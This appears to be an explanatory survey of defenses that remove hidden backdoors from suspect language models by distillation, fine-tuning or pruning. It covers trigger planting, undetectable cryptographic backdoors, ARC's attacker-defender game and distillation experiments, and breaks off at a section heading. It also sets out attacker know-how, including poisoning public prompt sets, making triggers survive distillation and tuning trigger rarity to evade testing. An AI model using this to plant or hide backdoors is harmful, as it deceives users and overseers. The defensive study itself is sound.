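# Removing hidden behaviors from a suspect model by distillation, fine-tuning or pruning

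## Backdoors and the idea of removing them without finding them

A backdoor is a change to a machine-learning model that makes it behave differently on certain rare inputs and normally on the rest. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that sets off the different behavior. Usually only the person who plants a backdoor knows its trigger, so the model can do well on every routine test and still misbehave on demand. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced some standard cases, including a face-recognition network that identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person chosen by the attacker, and a traffic-sign detector that misreads signs with a Post-it note on them. In a language model, the trigger is usually a piece of text.

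Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, planted a very simple backdoor in small open language models. They fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on 2,000 instructions with answers. In 200 of these, they added the string "tq" to the instruction and replaced the answer with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The resulting models answer requests normally but refuse when the request contains "tq". These refusals do little harm, but an attacker could use the same string to trigger something worse, such as code with a security hole in it.

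Someone who has downloaded a model may wonder whether it contains a backdoor. This position is common. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, from third parties. The downloaded model is called the suspect model, whether or not it contains a backdoor. The clean function is what the model would compute if it had no backdoor. If a request to name three French rivers has "tq" at the end, the clean function still names three rivers.

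Nobody has a copy of the clean function, but it is useful to reason about because the suspect model agrees with it on almost all ordinary inputs. The disagreement rate, ε, is the probability that the two differ on an input drawn from the ordinary distribution. In the example, ε is roughly the chance that an ordinary user types "tq". The attacker needs ε to be tiny because a backdoor that fired often would show up in testing.

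### Why a defender might skip detection

One reason not to rely on finding a backdoor before removing it is that the search may be infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will reveal.

Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a small signature checker to the model. If fine details of the input encode a valid signature, the checker overrides the normal output; otherwise the original model answers. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. However, a tester who inspects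 the model's internals may notice the checker.

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights, but only in a simple kind of network with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution that looks like the usual bell curve in every direction except one secret direction, along which it has stripes. For someone who doesn't know that direction, telling this distribution from the usual one is as hard as solving certain lattice problems that modern cryptography relies on.

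Since 2022, this work has moved somewhat closer to the large networks people use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result (the tester sees all the weights) to deep networks. Their backdoor stays hidden, up to a small error, even from a tester with unlimited computing power. It is of an unusual kind, a secret vector that one can add to any input while barely changing the output. They also point out that in the striped construction, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger manipulations than the key provides. Their theorem needs a first layer of frozen random weights, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs. An ordinary language model, which trains its first layer too, does not meet those conditions.

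*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the other direction for backdoors like "tq", where the attacker acts only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on such examples installs the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, then a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn that rule the same way. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

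So cryptography does not protect "tq". The difficulty is getting the examples. There are only 676 two-letter strings in lower case, so a defender could try them all, but three random words from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10¹⁴ combinations. Search methods that exploit the weights do much better than blind trial, and Kaneko got usable examples from one of them for moderately complicated triggers. However, that search looked for inputs that make the model produce the attacker's phrase, which was already known. A defender who doesn't know the hidden behavior has no such target. This practical obstacle seems to me a better reason than the cryptographic one to consider skipping detection for today's language models.

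The alternative is to treat every suspect model with a procedure that would remove a backdoor if there were one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone needing to see them and does no harm if there are none. The comparison comes from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, who spoke of hand sanitizer in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*.

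A toy case shows that errors can be removed without being located. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, then use P to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three calls uses a random input, so all three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), and a majority vote over many repetitions is almost certainly correct. This holds even if P is always wrong on the pair x and y.

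The 2024 paper carries this over to machine learning with proofs. A cleaned model counts as safe if it comes out essentially the same whatever the attacker did, as though the defender had drawn it from a set of clean models fixed in advance. The defender needs to assume only that the suspect model has good average accuracy, which is easy to check. But the proofs also require the true answers to lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or another function with a suitably simple structure. Language tasks don't have such a structure, and the cleaning procedures used on language models come without this guarantee. Some backdoors also resist some kinds of cleaning. For example, the 2022 signature construction can persist through further gradient-based training.

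### What each procedure keeps of the suspect model

In relearning, the defender chooses a collection of inputs, called the transfer set, sends them to the suspect model (the teacher), and trains a separate model (the student) on the outputs. The student is often a smaller model that has already had general training elsewhere. It receives none of the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's outputs. If "tq" never occurs in the transfer set, the student may see no example of the refusal that "tq" causes.

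Fine-tuning trains the suspect model further on data the defender trusts. The answers in this data may come from people or from a different model, and using a different model is called off-model fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than relearning because the model already has its abilities. But the model also starts with the backdoor, and training on requests without "tq" may do little to change whatever produces the refusal.

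Pruning deletes some of a network's weights and keeps most of them. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, the defender runs clean inputs through the network and records each neuron's average activity. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls below a set limit. The defender assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary inputs leave inactive. A related approach replaces part of the network with new values instead of deleting it.

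Relearning has two main forms, both of them kinds of distillation, and the difference between them matters for what a student can pick up. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores z into probabilities q by the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1 and a higher value evens the probabilities out. The model then draws one token at random according to q and moves on. Sequence distillation trains the student on the text that results from these draws. Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's full output probabilities at every step, including those of all the tokens the teacher did not draw. Sequence distillation needs nothing more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. Logit distillation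 needs access to the probabilities, and is simplest when the two models share a vocabulary. Many experiments mix the two; Sumit and colleagues gave half the weight to matching probabilities, at a temperature of 2.

The teacher's probabilities contain much information that its text does not. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier that, when shown a BMW, assigns "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than that of "carrot". The student can learn something from this ratio about how the teacher generalizes. This is useful for compressing a model but less clearly desirable when the teacher is suspect, because the student can learn behavior that its training examples don't show. In one of the paper's tests, a student whose transfer set contained no 3s correctly labeled 98.6% of handwritten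 3s after an adjustment to a single bias term.

None of these methods began as a defense against backdoors. Hinton and colleagues, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana, developed distillation to compress a large model or a group of models into one small enough to deploy, and engineers had long pruned networks to save computation. In 2018, Liu and colleagues used pruning and fine-tuning to remove backdoors and recommended combining them, since neither alone was enough against an attacker who anticipated it. Distillation followed in 2020, when Yoshida and Fujino, in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, distilled a backdoored image classifier on clean, unlabeled images, reasoning that clean images do not activate the backdoor and so transfer only clean knowledge. In a companion paper that year, *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison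 Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, they also used disagreements between teacher and student to identify the poisoned training images.

### What counts as success

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) has a compact definition of removal for a language model. Write p(· | x) for the suspect's distribution over answers to a prompt x, p′ for the same thing after treatment, and τ(x) for the prompt with the trigger inserted. Removal then means

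p′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p(· | x) and p′(· | x) ≈ p(· | x).

A backdoor has been removed when the treated model answers a triggered prompt as the suspect model would have answered it without the trigger, and still answers ordinary prompts as before. For example, if the trigger "tq" made the suspect model refuse, a treated model that responds to "tq" with gibberish has stopped refusing but doesn't meet this definition.

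That paper's method assumes the defender knows the trigger. Without that knowledge, the first test of success is harder because the behavior must be gone on a trigger the defender has never seen. Some current work tries to achieve this using triggers the defender does know. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) puts eight backdoors into language models and removes one at a time to see how this affects the others.

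The second test is whether the model keeps its ability, which seriously constrains relearning in particular. Sumit and colleagues' Qwen students scored 17 to 20 percentage points below their teachers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, although a student with a sixth of its teacher's parameters would score somewhat lower anyway.

Third, a removal procedure is worth having only if it needs less trusted data or computing power than training a new model. A defender with plenty of both can always discard the suspect model and train a replacement, which gets rid of the backdoor completely. Studies of image classifiers therefore tend to give the defender the suspect model's weights and a small set of clean examples, but no examples containing the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues made this a condition for inclusion in their survey.

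Experimenters score the first test by the attack success rate, which is how often the trigger produces the hidden behavior. This rate means little by itself, since a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 100% on "tq". Experimenters therefore also measure the false trigger rate, which is how often the hidden behavior appears without the trigger. Sumit and colleagues measured it on plain prompts and on prompts containing one of six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv". When they trained Qwen teachers with "tq" at the end of the instruction, the teachers refused 99.5% of the time on "tq", 0.3% on plain prompts, and 99% on the other strings. The teachers had learned something closer to "refuse after any odd two-letter ending" than to "refuse after tq", which the attack success rate alone would not have revealed.

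Measuring the attack success rate requires inputs that contain the trigger, and only someone who knows the trigger can make them. In an experiment, that is the researcher who planted the backdoor. A defender with a real suspect model can check accuracy on clean data and watch for odd behavior in ordinary use, but cannot tell whether the attack success rate has fallen to zero or has not changed. In Liu and colleagues' pruning experiments, the attack success rate dropped sharply once they had removed enough neurons, but a defender cannot see when this happens and has to use accuracy on clean inputs to decide when to stop pruning.

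## Why a student can miss a rare trigger: the argument and its conditions

If none of the teacher's answers shows the backdoor, the training data are the same as a clean teacher would produce, so the student can't learn the backdoor from them. The probability that no answer shows it depends on the disagreement rate ε and the number of queries m.

Suppose the defender draws every query independently from the ordinary distribution. The suspect model and the clean function agree on any one query with probability 1 − ε, so they agree on all m queries with probability

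(1 − ε)ᵐ ≈ e^(−εm).

When the suspect teacher and the clean function agree on every training input, the training data are exactly what the clean function would have produced. The student therefore turns out exactly as it would have with a clean teacher, whatever its architecture or training method. The defender never finds out whether the two agreed, but the result doesn't depend on knowing.

If ε = 10⁻⁶, so that one ordinary input in a million sets off the backdoor, the chances are these:

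| Queries (m) | Expected number that show the backdoor | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |

The chance of missing the trigger stays high while m is well below 1/ε and falls towards zero soon after m passes it. A student trained on ten million queries will have seen about ten examples of the hidden behavior. The argument doesn't establish whether the student learns the backdoor from so few, so that has to be tested by experiment.

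A more careful version of the argument covers the cases in between. If two training runs use the same queries and random seed, but one has the suspect model as teacher and the other has the clean function, the runs are identical unless some query hits the backdoor. So the probability that a student has any given property, such as refusing requests that contain "tq", differs between the two teachers by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 queries, that is 9.5 percentage points. If 2% of the clean function's students refuse requests that contain "tq", at most 11.5% of the suspect model's students will.

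This argument applies however the backdoor works and however well the attacker has hidden it. For example, a defender who chooses queries without the secret key will almost certainly never trigger the signature backdoor of 2022, so the student trains on clean data. The same property that prevents a tester who can only send queries from finding the backdoor also keeps it out of the student.

### What the argument takes for granted

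The queries must come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. The argument depends on how often the trigger occurs in the transfer set, which can be very different from how often it occurs in ordinary use. If the defender downloads prompts from a public collection where the attacker has planted triggers, the rate could be one in a hundred instead of one in a million.

The attacker only needs to know the prompts. If the defender always uses the same published list of 50,000 prompts, the attacker can build a model that misbehaves on a few dozen of them and almost nowhere else. Averaged over all ordinary inputs, ε is still tiny, but the queries are no longer random draws for this model. The defender can avoid this problem by sampling prompts after receiving the model. Prompts written by the suspect model itself are the worst choice, because the attacker can influence all of them.

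The argument also assumes hard labels, meaning that the teacher returns only its answer and not its probabilities. A backdoor could shift the probabilities slightly on every input without changing the most likely answer. That shift would be missing from hard labels but present in every training example for a student that copies probabilities, which is one way a backdoor can survive distillation.

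The argument also assumes that the backdoored and clean functions agree exactly when the trigger is absent. But planting a backdoor by fine-tuning shifts all of the model's weights slightly, and so changes its behavior slightly everywhere. If this changes only one sampled token in 10,000, a 500-token answer can have about a 5% chance of differing from the clean function's answer. A transfer set of 1,000 answers would then contain about fifty altered ones. The changes might be as harmless as "however" in place of "but", but the formula above no longer applies because the training data no longer come from the clean function.

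Defining the clean function as the suspect model's own function, changed only to answer triggered inputs normally, makes the two agree exactly on all inputs without the trigger, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The clean function's ordinary answers may still carry traces of the backdoor, and a student could learn from them.

Finally, the argument applies only if the student can learn the task from m samples with m well below 1/ε. Whether this is possible depends on how much data the student needs, and most of the theory below is about this.

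### Being free of the backdoor and being right

The sampling argument shows that the backdoor has no influence on the student, but it does not show that the student answers the trigger input correctly.

A model might give sound medical advice but state a dangerous dose for one very rare drug. If the transfer set never mentions the drug, the student learns neither the dangerous dose nor the correct one from its teacher, so its answer will be a guess. The student of a model that refuses on "tq" is more likely to respond correctly, because language models usually ignore two stray letters at the end of a request anyway. But the argument so far covers only what the student didn't learn. Its behavior on an input unlike anything in its training data depends on how it generalizes.

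We can prove that the student is probably right on the trigger only if we restrict how the attacker chooses it. A student's error rate is an average over the input distribution. If the rate is 1%, the student is probably right on a random input, but it may be wrong on one that someone picks deliberately. An attacker who can predict which inputs students tend to get wrong can use one of them as the trigger. If the trigger is instead drawn at random from the ordinary input distribution, the attacker can't do this, and the average error rate applies to the trigger too.

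### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, built this restriction into a game between an attacker and a defender. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization in Berkeley. The game concerns a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, and it goes like this:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
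2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender, who can inspect the function in full and label as many random inputs with it as desired, decides which of the two pairs this is.

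The class F is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense wins with at least that probability against every attacker. Language models give longer answers than 0 or 1, so ARC's companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, suggests thinking of the game as reading a model's answer one bit at a time, perhaps skipping bits that reflect only phrasing.

The argument requires the attacker to choose f before seeing x*. To see why, consider a class in which every function outputs 1 on exactly one of a huge number of equally likely inputs, and 0 on all the others. An attacker who saw x* first could choose as f the function that outputs 1 on x*, and as f* the function that outputs 1 on some other random input. A defender given f* and x* would then have a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0. The honest pair looks the same, because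 the attacker has in effect removed an oddity from f instead of adding one. The defender can therefore do no better than guess at random, even though this class of functions is extremely simple.

The defender would be no better off if the attacker could choose the trigger. The attacker could find two functions that agree almost everywhere, use an input on which they differ as the trigger, and call either function the original. Drawing the trigger x* at random, after the attacker chooses the original function f but before it chooses the backdoored function f*, breaks this symmetry. The assumption is artificial, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that it fits hidden goals that arise in ordinary training.

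### How rare the difference has to be

The answer to the game depends on the VC dimension of F, written d here, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "output 1 if the number is above some cutoff" has VC dimension 1. Some cutoff gives any single number either label, but no cutoff gives the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0. A learner needs many examples to identify one function in a class with a high VC dimension.

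Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the best confidence that any defender can achieve, with no limit on computing power, as

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)).

The ½ is what a coin flip achieves, and Θ omits a constant factor. The proof shows that the best defender fails with probability between ½(d − 1)ε and 15dε, as long as these numbers are below one half. The defender's confidence can therefore tend to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

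The lower limit comes from an attacker who makes each input's label uninformative about the others. The attacker picks d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives each of d − 1 of them probability ε, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker then chooses f by labeling the rare inputs with coin flips. If the trigger x* falls on a rare input, the attacker makes f* by flipping f's label there and changing nothing else. On the rare inputs, f and f* each look like a list of coin flips, and the other labels carry no information about the label on x*, so the defender can only guess. The trigger lands on a rare input with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half of those games.

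The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′, relearns the function many times and takes a vote. Knowing the clean function's output on x′ would let the defender tell whether f′ is the clean function f or the backdoored function f*, because f* differs from f on the trigger by construction. So the defender labels random inputs with f′ and uses them to predict the label of x′. This step uses a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, which predicts the label of a new random input from m − 1 labeled examples with an error rate of at most d/m.

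A larger m makes the prediction better, but it also makes the examples more likely to include one on which f* and f disagree, in which case the error bound for learning f no longer applies. Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of such a batch below one in five. That is still far too high for a single attempt, so they repeat the whole procedure with fresh examples and take the majority vote, an idea they adapted from work by Hanneke and colleagues on data poisoning.

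If d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, then m is about 20,000. Each batch has an 18% chance of containing a contaminated example, and a prediction from an uncontaminated batch is wrong at most 100/20,000 = 0.5% of the time. Voting affects these two kinds of error quite differently.

Each batch is contaminated independently, so the fraction of contaminated batches is likely to be close to its average. With 1,400 batches, the chance that a quarter or more are contaminated is below 0.1%. The fraction of wrong predictions can be far from its average, because all the votes concern the same input, and most may be wrong if x′ is a hard one. The proof therefore uses a cruder bound, Markov's inequality, for prediction errors. If 0.5% of votes are wrong on average, then more than half can be wrong in at most 1% of games, and a quarter or more in at most 2%.

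When the defender holds the clean function, no batches are contaminated, and the defense fails at most 1% of the time. When the defender holds the backdoored function, the vote can go wrong only if at least a quarter of the votes come from contaminated batches or at least a quarter are prediction errors. The first almost never happens, so the defense fails at most about 2% of the time in this case. The coin flip makes the two cases equally likely, so the overall failure rate is at most about 1.5%. The attacker's construction above shows that no method could get it below about 0.05%. The 2% figure depends on the trigger being random, because the 0.5% error rate applies to x* only if x* was chosen at random.

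Across all batches, the defender labels 28 million inputs, and the backdoor shows in about 280 of them. Training a single student on the whole collection would expose it to all 280. Splitting the collection leaves about four in five batches with none of them.

With a single student instead of a vote, the same bounds give the best result at m ≈ √(2d/ε), or about 4,500 examples, where the failure rate is at most √(2dε), or about 4.5%. A single student therefore succeeds under the same condition as the vote, that ε is small compared with 1/d, but the limit on its failure rate falls only with the square root of dε. If ε were 10⁻⁷, the limits would be about 0.45% for one student and 0.015% for the vote.

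The theorem is about flagging an input at run time, not producing a clean model. The 1994 method predicts the label of one input at a time, any single batch has a fair chance of being contaminated, and the guarantee concerns one random trigger, not every input an attacker might try. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because the 2022 constructions had ruled out, in general, finding a backdoor by examining the model alone. A defender who instead trains one student to replace the suspect model has only the earlier assurance that, with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the backdoor had no influence on the student.

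Christiano and colleagues also analyze a strategy in which the defender draws a random function from the neighborhood of the suspect model and flags the input if the two disagree on it. They call this the Boltzmann strategy, after the distribution that physicists use for systems at a given temperature. The defender starts with a prior P, which assigns a weight to each function in the class, and draws a function h with probability proportional to P(h)·exp(−m·|h − f′|), where |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which h and the suspect model differ. Here m acts as an inverse temperature, so a higher m tends to keep h closer to the suspect model. Replacing f by f* moves the center of the neighborhood by at most ε, which changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), or about 7 when m = 1/ε. So if functions drawn near f are hardly ever wrong on x*, functions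 drawn near f* are seldom wrong on it either. With a suitable prior, the failure rate is at most of order dε·log(1/dε), slightly worse than relearning with a vote. But the Boltzmann strategy needs only one draw, and an approximate version could add random noise to the suspect model's weights without training anything from scratch. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider it more promising than relearning for catching real backdoors.

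### Defenders with limited computing power

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so Theorem 4.1 shows only what is possible in principle. Corollary 5.2 of the same paper shows that every efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable class has an efficient defense. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random labeled examples. The proof is the same as the theorem's, except that the PAC learner replaces the exponential-time method. About 200·ln(1/δ) votes are enough for a failure rate of δ, which is about 920 votes when δ is 1%.

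However, ε has to be smaller than one over some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. This is the exact form of the earlier requirement that the student succeed with few enough samples. The student can need at most about 1/(5ε) of them.

Efficient learning is sufficient for efficient defense, but it isn't necessary. Christiano and colleagues prove this with an artificial class of random functions. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* that is close enough to f. They know of no natural class that has an efficient defense but no efficient learner. For small decision trees, they show that defense can at least be much faster than learning. Such a tree classifies an input by checking one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender needs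 no examples and can flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. This works because f and f* disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs. Hence at least one of the two trees must check many bits before it classifies x*. A small tree has few leaves, so a random input rarely reaches a deep one, and the long path is therefore almost certainly the one in f*. Christiano and colleagues call defenses like this one mechanistic, because they detect the backdoor from how the tree computes its answer, and regret having so few examples of them.

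Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for general programs. This result, Theorem 5.5 of the paper, applies to polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, according to ARC. The proof relies on an obfuscator, a procedure that rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from.

The attacker's clean function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it still works on every other input but gives no hint of the correct output for x*. The backdoored function is an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key and has the wrong output for x* hard-coded.

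A third circuit shows why the defender can't tell the clean function from the backdoored one. It uses the punctured key but has the correct output hardcoded. This circuit matches the clean function on every input, so obfuscation hides which of those two the defender has. It differs from the backdoored function only in the hardcoded bit, which looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. Therefore, no polynomial-time defender can distinguish the clean function from the backdoored one noticeably better than by random guessing.

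In this construction ε is 2⁻ⁿ for inputs of n bits, small enough that a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win. By the sampling argument, the student almost certainly never sees the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't influence it. Relearning still fails, because no efficient student can learn a pseudorandom function from examples. The student's predictions on new inputs are right only about half the time, so they don't help check the suspect model's answer on x*.

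Nobody expects ordinary training to produce this construction, but an attacker could build it by hand, because in the game the attacker writes f* directly. Kaneko points out that the obfuscation barrier does not arise when an attacker works only through the labels of poisoned training examples, because that attacker cannot choose the function. However, that result is about reconstructing the trigger rule from labeled examples, and the proof does not apply to removing a backdoor without knowing its rule.

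### When relearning is worth the cost

Relearning is useful only if it is easier than training a new model on trusted data. Goldwasser and colleagues, in their 2024 work on removal without detection, show two situations in which querying the suspect model gives no real advantage. The first is when a method has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. A theorem that Feldman proved in 2009 implies that a learner who can ask for the label of any chosen input then has no real advantage over one who sees only random labeled examples, even if all the suspect model's answers are correct. The second is when the true labels have no structure, as in a table of coin flips, so a learner can't use some entries to predict the rest. A method that uses k trusted examples and q queries can do no better than a learner who draws roughly 2(k + q) trusted examples.

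Goldwasser and colleagues improve on learning from scratch by relying on true labels with a simple structure. Their setting is nearly the reverse of the game above, where the attacker chooses the distribution and the clean function, and the trigger is random. Here the attacker controls neither the distribution nor the true labels, but may choose the input on which the defender wants an answer. If the labels are close to a linear function of n variables, learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to n. Their procedure uses no trusted examples, and its number of queries does not grow with n. It draws two random points that lie on a straight line with the input, queries the suspect model at both, extrapolates from the outputs to the input, and takes the median over many repetitions. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so the attacker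 can't have corrupted many of them. The answer can be imprecise, because small errors in the suspect model's outputs can grow by a factor proportional to n.

These lower bounds count a query and a trusted example equally, but a query takes only a little computing time, while a trusted answer to a hard question may take an expert an hour. Relearning can therefore help a defender who has many prompts and few trusted answers, even where it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. The defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues is an extreme case, with no trusted labels.

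Where trusted text is plentiful, as in general language training, the choice between distillation and ordinary training on text depends on computing power. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary training only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and when the amount of student training stayed below a limit that grows with the student's size. Given enough data or computing power, distillation did no better than ordinary training.

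A defender with a suspect model already has a teacher, so relearning from it can take less compute when the student's training budget is limited. This advantage disappears if the defender has a large compute budget and wants the best model it can produce. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, students also got worse once their teachers improved beyond some point. Those students learned from the teacher's full probabilities rather than its answers, so the sampling argument does not cover the kind of distillation that produced these savings.

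### What this means for large networks

ARC's post describes the VC dimension of a neural network as similar to its number of parameters. The known bounds are somewhat higher. For networks with piecewise linear units and W parameters in L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) puts the VC dimension between WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W, up to constant factors. For transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved an upper bound of order LW·log(TW), where T is the input length, and constructed a case that nearly reaches it, in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*. They replaced the usual attention mechanism with "hard" attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score, because the usual mechanism can make the VC dimension grow much faster.

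Even at the lower figure, one per parameter, nobody could run this defense as it stands on a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With d = 10⁹, keeping the failure rate at 1.5%, as in the worked example, would require an ε of 10⁻¹². Each batch would then contain 200 billion labeled inputs, and the proof requires more than a thousand batches. With 30 layers and inputs of 4,000 tokens, the transformer bound would multiply d by nearly a thousand, ignoring constants.

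Relearning may still work for large networks, because the VC dimension describes the worst case, in which the attacker can concentrate the distribution on inputs that give no information about each other. Ordinary language is not like that, and trained networks generalize from far fewer examples than the bounds suggest. Kaneko calls the VC bound loose at the scale of current language models. ARC makes the same point about neural networks in general, and adds that a defense based on learning benefits whenever learning is easier than the theory predicts. The sampling argument should therefore use the number of queries an actual student needs to become good enough, which can only be found by experiment.

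The number of queries depends mostly on where the student starts. A student that already has general training from a trusted source may need only tens of thousands of answers from the suspect model. If each query contains the trigger with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, a set of 50,000 queries misses it with probability 0.95. A student that learns language from scratch may need 10¹¹ queries or more, and would then encounter the same trigger about 100,000 times. It would be likely to miss only a far rarer trigger. For example, if a particular three-word combination appeared in one query out of 10¹⁴, a set of 10¹¹ queries would miss it with probability 0.999.

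An attacker who expects relearning therefore has a reason to make the trigger more common, as long as testing is still unlikely to reveal it. Tests usually contain far fewer prompts than transfer sets. At ε = 10⁻⁵, someone who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once, while a million answers used to train a student will include about ten examples of it.

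## Experiments in which distillation removed the backdoor

According to the sampling argument, a student won't learn a backdoor if the trigger never appears in its transfer set. Most experiments break two of the argument's assumptions, because the student copies the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers, and the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor has slightly changed the teacher's behavior on all inputs. The prediction has still mostly held for naive triggers, which are rare strings or patterns that the attacker chose without considering whether the backdoor would survive distillation.

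De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. In each one, the trigger makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The students started as clean copies of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse such requests, and learned to match the teachers' probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. De Muri and colleagues then gave every model 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had another language model judge the answers. The models complied this often, in percent:

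| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| MTBA | any of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | all three of these together | 36.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | 21.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
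| RLHF-p | "SUDO" | 93.3 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The strongest backdoor, "SUDO", fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. The trigger did not raise compliance in three of the six students, and raised it by at most 3 percentage points, or about nine requests out of 300, in the other three.

The students were as large as their teachers and did no worse than them on three standard benchmarks. The "SUDO" teacher was weaker than the others, scoring 38% on MMLU against 46% for a clean Llama 2, and its student also scored 38%. So distillation changed that student considerably without giving it the backdoor.

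This test was fairly easy to pass, though. Five of the six teachers responded to their own trigger less than 40% of the time. The trigger words occur in about 1% or fewer of Alpaca's instructions, usually in harmless requests, where a helpful answer looks normal. The "SUDO" teacher complied with 12.7% of harmful requests even without a trigger, but its student did not pick up this tendency. The transfer set left out both the triggers and the kind of request on which these teachers misbehave.

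A backdoor that makes a model refuse is a harder test, because a refusal can occur in response to any ordinary prompt. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, planted one in Qwen3 and Gemma models. They then trained students on these teachers' written answers to prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions with human-written answers. With the trigger, the teachers refused 99 to 100% of the time and the students 0 to 3%, compared with 0 to 1.5% for the same students before distillation. These figures are for the trigger that transferred best of the four they tried. It combines common words, using a method that De Muri and colleagues designed to make backdoors survive distillation.

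When students were trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same prompts, they refused 19 to 85.5% of the time. Students trained on sampled text therefore learned much less of this backdoor. Training on sampled text also reduced ability only slightly. In a control run with a clean teacher, a small Qwen student scored the same as before on one set of science questions and 0.8 points lower on another.

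### How many triggered prompts it takes

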